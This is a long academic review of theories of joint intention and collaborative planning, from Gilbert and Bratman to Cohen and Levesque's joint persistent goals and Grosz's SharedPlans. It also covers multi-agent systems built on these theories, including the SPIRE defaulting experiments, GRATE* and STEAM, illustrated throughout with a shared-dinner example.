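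In Gilbert's best-known example, Jack and Sue are walking together, and Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, and Gilbert infers that he is obliged to walk in a way that lets them stay together. He owes this to Sue in particular, so a passer-by couldn't release him from it. On Gilbert's view, a joint commitment begins when everyone has expressed readiness for it, and it ends only when everyone agrees to end it. According to Grosz and Hunsberger's *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, Gilbert holds that a person's share in a joint commitment neither is a personal commitment nor requires one.

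Tuomela's later work bases joint intention on agreements, which oblige the participants to adopt the relevant intentions. The participants intend in what he calls the we-mode, which he says doesn't reduce to intending as a private individual. He also requires them to share the group's reasons. This seems too strict, because legislators from rival parties can pass a law together even if each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

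Bratman agrees that partners often have obligations to each other, but he explains these by ordinary moral principles about promises, assurances and reliance. He also describes shared activities that seem to involve no obligation to continue. Two admirers of Ayn Rand might sing a duet after telling each other that neither is obliged to finish it, or two people might wickedly raid a village together and one of them get lazy about looting. Gilbert replies that the lazy raider still has a non-moral obligation to his partner, and that such obligations hold even if one partner coerced the other into joining. This makes Gilbert's theory consistent, but it also makes it harder to see why anyone should care about having such an obligation.

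Critics also object that people can leave some shared activities without permission, and that expressing readiness to each other may itself be a shared activity, which would make the account circular.

Obligations don't seem necessary to explain how people coordinate. In Bratman's string quartet example, the cellist keeps in time with the violist because she intends that they play the piece together, with parts that fit. But partners also need to know when the joint activity has failed or ended, and each intending to play their part doesn't guarantee that anyone will tell them.

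### The convoy

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, illustrate this point with two drivers, A and B. B follows A until B knows the way home. Suppose each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe this. Levesque and colleagues attribute essentially this model of joint intention to Tuomela and Miller and to Grosz and Sidner's original SharedPlans.

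If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he can no longer intend to lead B there. Nothing in the arrangement then stops him from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. Similarly, if B recognises a street and knows the rest of the way, he can pull over to enjoy the view without telling A.

The arrangement can fail even if neither of these things happens. When B stops because of engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. B may anticipate this and be afraid to stop. Even if A would wait, B may not know that. Each level of doubt can lead to another, until the convoy breaks up even though both drivers meant well.

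### From a persistent goal to a joint one

Levesque and colleagues want a definition from which it follows that the drivers will keep each other informed. They begin with one agent. An agent *x* has a persistent goal *p*, for a reason *q*, when:

PGOAL(*x*, *p*, *q*) ⇔ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇*p*) ∧ UNTIL([BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, ¬*q*)], GOAL(*x*, ◇*p*))

Here ◇*p* means that *p* will be true at some point, and □¬*p* means that it never will. The agent believes that *p* is false, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* is impossible, or that the reason *q* no longer holds. An agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done it while believing throughout that it was doing it.

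The obvious way to extend this to a team, replacing belief with mutual belief, doesn't work. Kate and Dan would both have to keep the goal until they *mutually* believe that it is achieved or impossible. If Dan alone discovers that it is impossible, he drops it before there is any mutual belief, because he can't keep a goal that he believes he can't achieve. By the definition, he and Kate then never had a joint goal. Letting both of them drop the goal as soon as mutual belief lapses would be no better, because any doubt would then end the commitment, as it did in the convoy.

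Levesque and colleagues therefore require something weaker of each member after the start, which they call a weak goal. The table gives Dan's weak goal toward Kate, with dinner as *p*:

| What Dan believes | What he must want | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner isn't made yet, but is still possible | That they make it | GOAL(*D*, ◇*p*) |
| Dinner is made | That he and Kate mutually believe this | GOAL(*D*, ◇MB(*D*, *K*, *p*)) |
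| Dinner is impossible | That he and Kate mutually believe this | GOAL(*D*, ◇MB(*D*, *K*, □¬*p*)) |
| There is no longer any reason to make dinner (not in the 1990 version) | That he and Kate mutually believe this | GOAL(*D*, ◇MB(*D*, *K*, ¬*q*)) |

Writing WG for a weak goal, the definition of a joint persistent goal is:

JPG(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*) ⇔ MB(*x*, *y*, ¬*p*) ∧ MB(*x*, *y*, GOAL(*x*, ◇*p*) ∧ GOAL(*y*, ◇*p*)) ∧ UNTIL([MB(*x*, *y*, *p*) ∨ MB(*x*, *y*, □¬*p*) ∨ MB(*x*, *y*, ¬*q*)], MB(*x*, *y*, WG(*x*, *y*, *p*) ∧ WG(*y*, *x*, *p*)))

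At the start, Kate and Dan mutually believe that dinner isn't made and that each wants them to make it. From then on, they mutually believe that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that dinner is made, impossible or pointless.

The last row of the table matters if, say, the guests cancel and only Dan sees the message. Dinner is still possible, so the 1990 version requires him to keep wanting to make it until he and Kate mutually believe that nobody is coming, but it doesn't give him the goal of telling her. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) adds that goal. MIT OpenCourseWare's reading notes on that paper likewise list success, unachievability and irrelevance as things a team has to be able to communicate.

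Members of a team jointly intend an action when they have a joint persistent goal of having done it together, while mutually believing throughout that they were doing it. This definition explains why people say "Ready?" before lifting a piano and "uh-huh" while someone gives them instructions. Levesque and colleagues prove that members of a team with a joint persistent goal each have an individual persistent goal with the same content. But it doesn't follow that each member intends to do their own part regardless of whether the others do theirs, since lifting one end of a piano alone would be pointless.

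This theory defines joint intention using only the beliefs and goals of individuals, so it needs no group mind. But it doesn't reduce joint intention to ordinary individual intentions, because the definition relies on weak goals, which are a different attitude. Grosz and Hunsberger therefore classify the theory as reducing joint intention to individual attitudes of another kind.

### Dan burns the lasagna

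Suppose Kate is out buying cream when Dan burns the lasagna, and he has no more noodles. Their joint persistent goal was to make the dinner they had agreed on, including lasagna, by nine. It follows that Dan will try to let Kate know:

1. Dan now believes that they can't make this dinner. His goals have to be consistent with his beliefs, so he gives up the goal of making it.
2. Kate doesn't know about the lasagna, so they don't yet mutually believe that the dinner is impossible. Dan must therefore still have the weak goal.
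3. He no longer wants to make this dinner and doesn't believe that it is made. The only way he can have the weak goal is by wanting the two of them to mutually believe that it is impossible.
4. He keeps this new goal until they do, provided he doesn't change his mind about the dinner. He will normally achieve it by telling her. If she had been in the kitchen and they had both seen the smoke, he wouldn't need to.

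The same reasoning applies if Dan learns that the goal is already achieved, for instance because a neighbour has brought the cream Kate went out for. With the 1991 addition, it also applies if the guests cancel.

SharedPlans doesn't contain a rule about reporting. Grosz and Kraus derive the report from Dan's intention that he and Kate make dinner:

1. Dan can't make the lasagna, so he no longer intends to. The plan for dinner has become partial, but only he knows this.
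2. He still intends that they make dinner, and no longer believes that they will.
3. He believes that telling Kate would help, because she could buy something else while she is out. By axiom A5, he forms a potential intention to tell her.
4. He checks this against his other commitments, finds no conflict, and calls her.

Telling Kate doesn't itself make dinner happen, so Grosz and Kraus must be reading A5 loosely, as covering acts that contribute to the result. On that reading, their derivation makes Dan's call part of an attempt to save dinner, whereas a joint persistent goal requires him only to announce that the dinner they agreed on is off. They would then have to form a new joint goal for a different meal.

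But the SharedPlans derivation depends on step 3. If the power fails and Dan believes that nothing can save dinner, he can't believe that telling Kate would help, so A5 gives him no reason to call. A5 also gives him no reason to report success, since it applies only to things he doesn't yet believe are true. He may still call for another reason, such as wanting Kate back in time to start the dessert. Cohen and Levesque's theory guarantees a report once the goal is achieved or impossible, while SharedPlans best explains a report made when the goal can still be rescued.

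### When Dan no longer wants to cook

Now suppose that nothing has gone wrong, but Dan decides at seven that he would rather see a film. Grosz and Kraus derived the report from his intention that they make dinner. He no longer has that intention, so A5 no longer applies. Grosz and Kraus say that he will consider explaining himself only if some further intention gives him a reason to. He might, for example, intend that Kate be willing to cook with him again, and believe that she won't be if he just disappears. Some people explain themselves in this situation and others don't, and Grosz and Kraus point out that one can design computer agents to do either.

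This describes people accurately, but it protects Kate least when she most needs it, since she may go on frying mushrooms for a dinner that Dan has abandoned. Gilbert would say that Dan owed it to her to get her agreement first. Bratman could say that he had a moral duty not to let her rely on him. Grosz and Hunsberger later dealt with the problem by making changes to such intentions depend on group decisions.

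The definition of a joint persistent goal can't describe a commitment that somebody really made and then broke. Dan may give up dinner only if he believes that it is made, impossible or pointless, and he believes none of these. If he leaves anyway, the last clause of the definition was false from the start, so he and Kate never had a joint persistent goal, however sincerely they agreed. A designer can get around this by choosing a suitable *q*, such as "we both still want to do this". If Dan changes his mind, *q* becomes false and he may leave, but under the 1991 version he must try to make the change mutually known. This seems about right for a dinner between friends.

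### What each theory covers

| | Bratman | Grosz and Kraus | Levesque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meshing plans | Each intends that the detailed plans be compatible | Each intends that the other be able to do her part, and may not hold intentions believed to conflict with this | Each wants the whole action done, so won't intentionally make the other's part impossible |
| Partial plans | People fill in their plans over time, under pressure to find means | The definitions specify what a group needs when it lacks a recipe or hasn't assigned a step | The 1990 theory covers only actions with every step specified |
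| Help | Each is under rational pressure to help, because the other's part belongs to what each intends | Separate axioms lead agents to consider helping | An agent may redo his own part if his partner has trouble, but there is no detailed account of help |
| Notification | No general requirement, though moral duties often apply | Only if it serves something the agent still intends | Required whenever a member learns privately that the goal is achieved or impossible |

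SharedPlans is the most useful of these theories for working out a plan together. Grosz and Kraus regard the fixed duty to notify as too rigid, and prefer agents that weigh reporting against their other intentions. But the duty also gives a partner a reason to keep working. If Kate hasn't heard from Dan for half an hour, she can reasonably keep cooking, because he would have told her if dinner were off. Levesque and colleagues compare working without this duty to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and both end up worse off. If everyone stops work at the first doubt, the project fails even when nothing is wrong. Under SharedPlans, Kate can conclude from Dan's silence that dinner is still on only if she knows enough about his other intentions.

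A designer can use SharedPlans to plan a joint activity and a joint persistent goal to determine when it ends. STEAM, a later program for teams of agents, combined ideas from both theories.

### Groups whose members don't think about the group

All these theories concern groups whose members have beliefs about one another. Singh (1990), in *Group Intentions*, objects that many groups don't work this way. A building team can intend to put on a roof even if its bricklayers don't care about the roof and leave for another job once the walls are up. An army can intend to attack even if some of its conscripts are pacifists. The United Nations Security Council intends to censure a country if a majority of its members do and no permanent member objects, so the rule treats permanent members differently from the others. Ants may not even be aware of being in a group.

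Singh concludes that one shouldn't try to reduce social structure to mental states such as mutual belief. He describes a group's intentions through its internal structure and the strategies its members follow. A strategy here is an abstract description of what an agent does and what it waits for. An observer can attribute a strategy even to an agent that doesn't represent any plans.

Singh was criticising the original SharedPlans theory and the work of Cohen and Levesque. The 1996 version of SharedPlans meets part of the objection, since it allows subgroups to have their own plans and doesn't require every member to know the whole recipe. But it still requires every member to intend that the group do the action, which excludes the pacifist conscripts. Members of the Security Council arguably share an intention to follow its voting rule, but the same can't be said of ants. Bratman avoids the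 problem by limiting his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. The objection seems to limit where such theories apply, but it doesn't count much against them as accounts of two people cooking. Singh suggests that the theories suit conversation better than other group action, because the main effects of conversation are on the participants' minds.

Singh also argues that a one-member group should intend exactly what its member intends, but that the theories would require her to have endless beliefs about her own intention. In Levesque and colleagues' logic, a joint persistent goal with oneself reduces to an ordinary persistent goal. But they assume that agents know all their own beliefs and goals, and Singh rejects such demands on simple agents.

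His point about communication is harder to answer. Agents can't establish mutual belief by exchanging messages if any message might get lost. Dan texts Kate about the lasagna, but he doesn't know that she has read the text. She replies, but doesn't know that he has read the reply, and so on. Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach mutual belief eventually. Without this assumption, Dan might never be free of his goal of informing her. Levesque and colleagues suggest that the escape clause *q* could set an expiry date, which would help if Kate and Dan both knew the deadline and could see a clock.

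Singh regards the duty to notify as a special convention that makes sense only in some groups. In *The cooperative problem-solving process*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1999) formalize conventions, commitments and intentions without assuming that agents are helpful by nature. Treating notification as a convention lets a designer fit it to the task. Kate needs to hear about the lasagna, but if one of a hundred volunteers picking up litter in a park goes home early, telling the other ninety-nine would probably take more effort than it saved.

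## How a group revises its plan and when a member may withdraw

The definition of a SharedPlan describes what Kate and Dan must believe and intend at a single moment, but their plan keeps changing. Suppose they have agreed to make dinner together tonight but haven't settled where. Kate decides on Martha's house because the oven is better, while Dan decides on Larry's because it is closer. Each has filled a gap in the plan, as a sensible person planning alone would, and each still intends that they make dinner together. But at seven o'clock they are at different houses, Kate with the mushrooms and Dan with the noodles.

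The example of the two houses comes from Grosz and Hunsberger, who argue that joint activity differs from individual activity mainly in how intentions change. Someone making a Caprese salad alone can decide whether to buy the tomatoes at a grocery store or a farmers' market without anyone else having to change their mind, while Kate and Dan have to change their intentions together.

### Cultivating an intention

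The 1996 theory connected an intention-to with means-ends reasoning but described no comparable process for an intention-that. Grosz and Kraus (1999), in *The Evolution of SharedPlans*, held that a theory of collaboration must also explain how partners form and carry out their plans bit by bit. They added a process for intention-that, called Cultivate. As Grosz and Hunsberger describe it, cultivating an intention-that gives the group a series of decisions to make. If Kate intends that she and Dan make dinner, they have to agree on a menu, who will cook what, and details such as the time, the place and the pan.

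This gets Kate and Dan to discuss the place. It doesn't guarantee that Dan, after agreeing to Martha's house, will make his own intention match the agreement, or that he won't later change it without telling Kate. Hunsberger's 2002 doctoral thesis added a constraint to deal with this, and Grosz and Hunsberger combined it with SharedPlans.

### The coordinated cultivation requirement

Grosz and Hunsberger call each member's intention that the group do its activity a *group-activity-related intention*. For the plan to be coherent, all these intentions must have the same content. They therefore propose the coordinated cultivation requirement, under which members update these intentions only in accordance with group decisions. The rule also restricts subgroups. If Joan joins as a third cook, Kate and Dan can't move the dinner without her.

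The requirement gives members a reason to talk. Kate has to fill the gaps in the plan, as she would if she were cooking alone, but she may not choose the place by herself, so she has to take part in whatever process the group uses to make decisions.

A group decision, in this model, is an agreement that creates obligations. Grosz and Hunsberger set out four main kinds. The last one takes two forms, depending on whether the job goes to one person or to several:

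| Group decision | What every member must do | What else particular members must do |
|---|---|---|
| Form a team to make dinner | Adopt the intention that the group make dinner, and change it only by group decision | – |
| Bind a parameter: the place is Martha's house | Replace the unspecified place in that intention with "Martha's house" | – |
| Select a recipe: appetizer, lasagna, dessert | Intend that some member or subgroup make each of the three | – |
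| Allocate the lasagna to Dan | Replace "that someone make the lasagna" with "that Dan make the lasagna" | Dan adopts an intention to make it, and the others intend that he be able to |
| Allocate the dessert to Kate and Dan, with Joan also in the group | Replace "that someone make the dessert" with "that Kate and Dan make the dessert" | Kate and Dan each adopt a new group-activity-related intention for the dessert, and Joan intends that they be able to make it |

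Here is how the choice of a house would go under these rules:

1. Kate and Dan each intend that they make dinner tonight at *p*, where *p* is a place they haven't chosen.
2. Cultivating her intention, Kate considers where they should cook and thinks of Martha's. She may not put "Martha's house" into her intention yet, so she suggests it to Dan.
3. Dan would prefer Larry's but can live with Martha's, and he says so. By their usual way of settling things, this makes it a decision of the group.
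4. Both are now obliged to replace *p* with "Martha's house", and they do.
5. The new intention raises further questions, such as how to get there and whether Martha has a lasagna pan.

Dan's intention to make the lasagna is his alone, because once he has the job, only he decides how to do it. He can choose his sauce without asking Kate. But he can't decide on his own to swap dishes with her, because they both now intend that *Dan* make the lasagna, and the requirement covers that shared intention.

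The coordinated cultivation requirement seems too rigid when a plan becomes impossible. If Dan burns the lasagna and has no more noodles, he can hardly keep intending that he and Kate serve it just because they haven't yet met to change the plan. Levesque and colleagues would let him drop that goal at once and tell her afterwards, but the requirement has no such exception.

### Reaching a decision

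People can settle a question by nodding and winking, but computer agents need a procedure specified in advance. For each procedure, Grosz and Hunsberger require the designer to state which inputs an agent can make, such as a proposal or a vote, when it may make them, which combinations of inputs establish a decision, and how the members learn the result. Hunsberger's thesis specified a voting protocol in this way and proved that it was robust under certain conditions.

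Members needn't all learn of a decision at the same time, as long as each can eventually verify it. Until then, their intentions may differ. If Dan agrees by text to hold the dinner at Martha's house and Kate hasn't looked at her phone, he may already be on his way while she is still waiting for an answer. This hardly matters for a dinner, but a designer whose agents act within seconds would want a procedure that informs everyone at once.

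Hunsberger and Grosz also designed an auction in which agents bid for parts of a proposed joint activity before committing to it. A bid can include time constraints to protect the bidder's existing commitments. For example, Dan could offer to make the lasagna only if he is free by eight. This deals with some conflicts before anyone has to break a promise.

Grosz and Hunsberger also designed an agent around the requirement. They started from the single-agent design of Bratman, Israel and Pollack, in which a filter discards options that conflict with existing plans unless an option is important enough to override the filter. In their example, the agent belongs to a group of musicians and receives an email about a concert on Friday. If it is already playing across the country that night, it will normally discard the offer. Otherwise it chooses a decision procedure, such as unanimous consent,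 and writes to the other musicians. It records their replies, and when all have agreed, it announces the decision. It adds the intention that they play the concert only after that announcement.

The group now needs transport and equipment. The agent's means-ends reasoner may generate options, such as borrowing a car with Bill or having Charlie bring the amplifiers, which the agent also proposes to the group. When the group decides that Bob will drive the van, Bob's agent adopts an intention to drive, and the others adopt an intention that Bob be able to drive. Grosz and Hunsberger present this as a design and report no trials of it.

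### Does this settle the dispute about joint intention?

Grosz and Hunsberger claim that their model meets the requirements of both individualists such as Bratman and philosophers who rely on we-intentions or obligations, without introducing a new kind of intention. Their model separates the content of an intention from the rules for changing it. Bratman builds the need for meshing plans into what each person intends. In Grosz and Hunsberger's model, Kate intends that they make dinner, and the rules for changing that intention keep it consistent with Dan's. Searle's dancers differ from the people running out of the rain because each dancer also intends that *they* run to the shelter, and may change this intention only with the group. The obligations that Gilbert and Tuomela describe come from group decisions.

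This helps designers because an agent can use nearly the same means-ends reasoner for solitary and joint plans, with separate components for group decisions.

The model reconciles Bratman and Gilbert less fully than they suggest. They write that it meets all the requirements they discuss, but they choose not to meet Gilbert's requirement that people can share an intention even if none of them personally intends to conform to it. They reasonably call the merit of this requirement debatable, but their claim should then be narrower. They also define a group decision as an agreement that entails obligations, so the model assumes the obligations that Bratman and Gilbert explain in different ways. It doesn't explain why Dan owes it to Kate to turn up at Martha's, or determine whether she may rebuke him if he doesn't.

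A defender of we-intentions could also reply that a person may revise an ordinary intention alone, so if Dan may not revise this one without Kate, perhaps it is already a different kind of attitude. I-intentions under a special rule and we-intentions without one may then describe the same thing, and a designer would have little reason to care which description is correct. Bratman holds that people can start collaborating without any group decision. Grosz and Hunsberger say that their model is consistent with this, but they work out only cases that begin with an explicit decision.

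### Leaving for a better offer

Under the 1996 theory, Dan, who would rather see a film than cook, had no duty to tell Kate he was withdrawing. Under the coordinated cultivation requirement, he can leave only through the group's procedure. If that procedure requires unanimous consent, Kate can veto his withdrawal, but if anyone may leave by announcing it, she gets only a warning. None of the four main kinds of decision dissolves a team or releases a member, though Grosz and Hunsberger allow for further kinds.

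A rule against withdrawing without the others' agreement would sometimes be a bad one. A computer administrator who has promised to back up some files should probably break the promise if another machine crashes and she is needed there. Grosz, Kraus and several colleagues had already studied agents that may break such commitments but incur a penalty. Their simulation system, SPIRE (SharedPlans Intention Reconciliation Experiments), tests how different penalties affect what the agents and the group earn. *Intention Reconciliation in the Context of Teamwork* (Sullivan, Glass and colleagues, 1999) introduces the problem with a student on a university's computer support team who has agreed to upgrade an operating system and is then offered a friend's ticket to a Nobel Prize winner's lecture at the same hour.

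*The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2002) reports the fullest version of the experiment. A team of 60 agents works for 52 simulated weeks of 40 time slots each. Each week a scheduler assigns 2,000 tasks worth between 5 and 100, and each task takes one agent one slot. In most of the experiments, agents picked at random also receive a total of 600 outside offers a week. Each offer conflicts with a task the agent has accepted and is worth between 100 and 195, at least as much as any task.

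An agent that takes the offer *defaults* on its task. If another agent is free, it does the task and earns the income. Otherwise the task goes undone. Either way the group incurs a cost, which all members share equally. The cost is larger when no other agent is free.

A group needs some way to discourage its members from defaulting. In the 1999 pilot, with 12 agents and no penalty beyond the shared cost, agents took more than 90% of the outside offers. On a scale where 1 is what the group would have earned if everyone had done their original tasks, the group earned about −2.7. Individual agents also lost money on average, even counting their outside income, because each had allowed for its share of the cost of its own defaults but not of everyone else's.

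### Two penalties and a conscience

Grosz and colleagues compared two penalties. Under the ranking policy, each agent has a score, *s*, which falls when it defaults:

*s*(next week) = 0.5 × *s*(this week) − *d* − 5*D*

Here *d* is the number of defaults for which a replacement was available and *D* is the number without one. An agent that starts at 0 and defaults twice with a replacement and once without drops to −7. After a week with no defaults, its score rises to −3.5. The scheduler assigns ten of each agent's roughly 33 weekly tasks by score, giving the best-paid ones to the agents with the highest scores.

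The discount policy assigns every task at random but cuts the pay for ten of each agent's tasks by an amount that depends on the reputations of the agent and the group. Under this policy, a higher score means a worse reputation, and the formula penalizes occasional defaults only lightly. Based on its own reputation alone, an agent with a score of 2 keeps about 92% of its pay on those tasks, one with a score of 5 keeps 52%, and one with a score of 10 keeps 4%.

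An agent deciding whether to default compares what it would gain now with what it would lose later. To calculate the later loss, it multiplies the income it expects to lose the following week by δ/(1 − δ), where δ is a number below 1 that measures how much it cares about the future. In an invented example, an agent has a task worth 40 and an offer worth 120, its share of the group's cost is 2, and it expects to lose 30 next week. Taking the offer would gain it 120 − 40 − 2 = 78 now. If δ is 0.4, the future loss counts as 20 and the agent defaults, but if δ is 0.8, the loss counts as 120 and it stays.

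Agents can also have *brownie points*, which represent an agent's own sense of being a good partner. An agent gains points by turning down an offer and loses them by defaulting, and it loses more if the task was valuable or the offer was worth little. Other agents never see the points. The experimenters set how heavily an agent weighs them against income.

### What the agents earned

When all the agents were alike, Grosz and colleagues looked for the settings that gave individuals the highest average income:

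| | Ranking policy | Discount policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best value of δ | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Best weight on brownie points | 10% | 0 |
| Compared with the other policy | Somewhat higher individual income | Higher group income from its tasks |

Under both policies, agents did best when they defaulted sometimes. Those that never defaulted missed the most valuable offers, and those that defaulted too often lost more through shared costs than they gained. Conscience helped only under the ranking policy. Grosz and colleagues suspect this is because agents find it harder to predict future income that depends on how everyone else behaves. The last row of the table needs some caution, because part of the discount represents customers paying less to a group with a bad reputation, and the ranking policy had no equivalent.

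Individual income also depended on the number of offers. Under the ranking policy, it rose as offers increased from 10% to 30% of the number of tasks, then fell at 50% and 75%. At 75%, no replacement was available for almost half the offers. Under the discount policy, agents reduced their defaulting more sharply, and their individual income kept rising slightly.

Mixed groups had a free-rider problem. *Intention Reconciliation by Collaborative Agents* (Sullivan, Grosz and Kraus, 2000) combined agents that gave future income a high weight with agents that gave it less, and agents that used brownie points with agents that didn't. In both experiments, the less responsible agents earned more individually because the others kept the shared costs low. But the group earned more from its tasks as the share of responsible agents grew.

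With far fewer outside offers, the result seemed to reverse. In a group where 11 out of 12 agents used brownie points, those agents averaged 0.950 and the rest 0.935. But Grosz and colleagues found in 2002 that the responsible agents' settings had happened to suit the lower number of offers. Once they chose the best settings for a moderate number of offers, slightly less responsible agents again did better.

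The less responsible agents gained only a small advantage, and a group made up entirely of them did worse than a group of responsible ones. Grosz and colleagues conclude that designers have little incentive to build free riders. That depends on designers being willing to ignore a small gain, and a company that runs thousands of agents might well want the extra few percent.

### Agents with set utilities

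Testing a rule in SPIRE can reveal problems that a designer could easily miss before putting it into a real system. In the 1999 pilot, defaults mostly rose as the agents got busier, although Sullivan and colleagues had expected them to fall because replacements would be harder to find. The scheduler still assigned each agent ten tasks by rank, always choosing the most valuable ones available. With more tasks to choose from, the assigned tasks were closer in value, so an agent lost less by having a low rank.

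The results depend on the payoffs, though. The experimenters made every offer tempting and divided the cost of each default equally, and Grosz and colleagues acknowledge that the equal division largely accounts for the free riding. If the defaulter paid the entire cost, hardly any agents would default. The agents also can't do most of what the theory of SharedPlans describes. They can't ask to be released, warn a partner or offer to swap tasks, and they don't intend that anyone else succeed. The experiments therefore measure how well penalties restrain self-interested agents, not whether agents that follow the coordinated cultivation requirement would work together better or how often people would leave a team for a better offer.

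One finding did survive a change of model. Das, Grosz and Pfeffer (2002), in *Learning and Decision-Making for Intention Reconciliation*, simplified SPIRE until the decision to default came down to one inequality. An agent with a task worth *T* takes an offer worth *O* if:

*O* − *T* > β(1 − γ)δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is the immediate gain. On the right, 1 − γ is how much one default lowers the agent's reputation, β is how much a point of reputation is worth to the agent on each task, and δ/(1 − δ) again weights the future. Since the right side is fixed, the agent can compare the gain with a single cutoff and ignore its current reputation. The formula leaves out the damage to the group's reputation, which lowers everyone's pay.

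Individual income was again highest at an intermediate level of defaulting, with a cutoff of about 2 in a model where the average task starts out worth roughly 1. In mixed groups, the frequent defaulters again earned more. Das and colleagues suggest charging a flat fee of 2 for each default instead of tracking individual reputations. This should remove the free riding by making every agent behave as if it had the best cutoff. However, it would also limit agents that might have found a better solution when circumstances changed.

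They then let agents learn their own cutoffs from experience. One learner among nine agents with a fixed cutoff of 2 earned 2.25 per period, close to the 2.26 earned with the best fixed cutoff they tried. When all ten agents were learning, they defaulted on at least 87% of their opportunities and earned 1.98, about the same as a group in which everyone takes any offer that beats the task. Das and colleagues attribute this to the agents' differing estimates of what a default costs. The incentive to free-ride might be enough to explain it, since each agent in a group of ten bears only a small part of the harm it does to the group's reputation. Two agents learning together, each bearing much more of that harm, earned 2.14.

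## Dialogue systems and agent teams built on the theories

In SPIRE, an agent cannot warn its partners that it is about to default. Nicholas Jennings built one of the first working agent teams based on a theory of joint intention because agents were not giving each other this kind of warning.

### GRATE* and the duty to report

In *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments*, Jennings (1992) began with GRATE, a program that let separate expert systems cooperate. In its main application, based on an electricity network in northern Spain, three agents dealt with faults. One read the alarms and determined whether they indicated a fault. Another identified the failed equipment. The third identified the area that had lost power, which helped the second check its diagnosis.

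The team became uncoordinated whenever something unexpected happened. An agent would keep working when another already knew the work was pointless, switch from a partner's request to a more important job without telling the partner, or wait for results that nobody was producing any more. GRATE had a rule for reporting finished tasks, but only because its designer had thought of that case.

For the next version, GRATE*, Jennings started from the joint persistent goal, which commits partners to telling each other when the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless. He added a separate commitment to the agreed plan, because a team that abandons one plan usually wants another for the same goal. An agent may give up the plan if, for example, it won't produce the result, or if somebody can't do a step or hasn't done it as agreed. An agent that drops either commitment must stop its own part of the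 work, tell the others why and suggest a remedy if it has one.

In the program, a joint intention is a record with slots for the motivation, the recipe, the participants, who does what, and when. The agent that notices a need for joint action invites others it believes can help, then chooses the smallest sufficient team and agrees on a time for each step. Agents schedule conflicting tasks by priority. In Jennings's example, the blackout agent intends to do a check from time 19 to 29 (priority 6) and to update its model of the network from 38 to 44 (priority 3). A joint diagnosis then requires it to find the blackout area from 20 to 35 (priority 7), so it moves the check to 36–46 and the update to 47–53.

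GRATE* treats two intentions as inconsistent only if their times overlap. This would keep Dan from whipping cream while he layers the lasagna, but it wouldn't stop Kate from using up the mushrooms an hour before he needs them. The record also contains no beliefs about beliefs. By accepting an invitation, an agent also accepts the rules for joint action, and the others can rely on this because the designer gave every agent the same rules.

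Jennings and Mamdani (1999), in *Using joint responsibility to coordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments*, compared three kinds of team on the fault-finding task:

- Responsible agents followed the GRATE* rules.
- Implicit agents had no joint intentions, but sent each other information they thought would be of interest.
- Selfish agents formed joint intentions as in GRATE*, but stopped without telling anyone when they saw that the work was doomed.

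The experiment measured wasted effort, the time agents kept working after the joint action became unsustainable, averaged over the three agents and 100 runs. The responsible teams wasted significantly less effort than the others, and their advantage grew as failures became more likely. The selfish teams, which had a joint plan but no duty to report, did worse than teams that had no joint plan but habitually passed on news. This suggests that much of GRATE*'s advantage came from the reporting.

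The selfish agents behave much like Dan, who leaves to see a film without telling Kate, as the 1996 SharedPlans theory permits. But the measure leaves out the effort of organising the team. Responsible teams always started later, because they formed a group and a plan from scratch each time, and slow messages delayed them more. Jennings reports in *Controlling Cooperative Problem Solving using Joint Intentions* that the extra processing was negligible.

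### STEAM and the helicopter pilots

Milind Tambe had similar trouble with simulated helicopter pilots for military training. At first each pilot had hand-written plans for coordinating with the others. These worked for two or three helicopters, but larger teams kept failing in new ways. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* lists nine examples. In one, a commander finished fighting and flew home without the company. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

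Tambe solved this in 1997 with STEAM, a set of 283 general rules about teamwork. Its main data structure is the team operator, which represents an activity of the whole team or a subteam, such as engaging the enemy. To start one, the leader broadcasts a request and each member confirms. Every agent keeps its own copy of a "team state", a list of what the team mutually believes. An agent can end a team operator only by updating this state, which normally means telling the others, so the commander can no longer just leave.

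These rules come from the theory of joint persistent goals. But one joint goal for a whole mission doesn't ensure that the pilots carry it out the same way, so STEAM builds a hierarchy of joint and individual intentions that resembles a partial SharedPlan. As in SharedPlans, a pilot needs to know that a teammate intends to do its part, but doesn't need to know how the teammate will do it.

STEAM also handles unassigned steps much as SharedPlans does. Designers specify how a team activity depends on its members' roles:

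| Relation | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every role is needed | OP ⇔ op₁ ∧ op₂ | Waiting while scouts inspect the battle position needs both scouts and a company that waits |
| Any one role is enough | OP ⇔ op₁ ∨ op₂ | The company can keep fighting as long as one member can |
| One role depends on another | op₁ ⇒ op₂ | A pilot flying in formation depends on the lead helicopter |

If the company reaches its holding point and nobody is assigned to scout, the first relation fails. The agents then form a joint intention to repair the plan. They look for a member or subteam that could scout and isn't doing a critical job. The replacement announces its new role and drops any commitments that conflict with it. If nobody suitable is left, the company returns home.

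### When a message is worth sending

A team that announced the start and end of every activity would send a great many messages, and in a hostile area each one may be a risk. STEAM therefore has agents compare the cost of speaking with the expected cost of silence. Let *B* be the benefit of ending an activity together, *C*c the cost of a message, τ the probability that the others don't already know the news, and *C*mt the cost of ending the activity out of step. If the message is sure to arrive, the expected values are:

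speaking: *B* − *C*c

staying silent: *B* − τ*C*mt

The agent speaks if τ*C*mt > *C*c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message costs 2 (*C*c) and there is a 0.1 chance (τ) that the others haven't seen what this pilot has seen. If the team has passed a landmark and confusion about it would cost 5 (*C*mt), the expected cost of silence is 0.5, so the pilot says nothing. If the pilot has seen an enemy tank and confusion would cost 100, the expected cost of silence is 10, so the pilot speaks. STEAM itself uses only "low", "medium" and "high" for these quantities.

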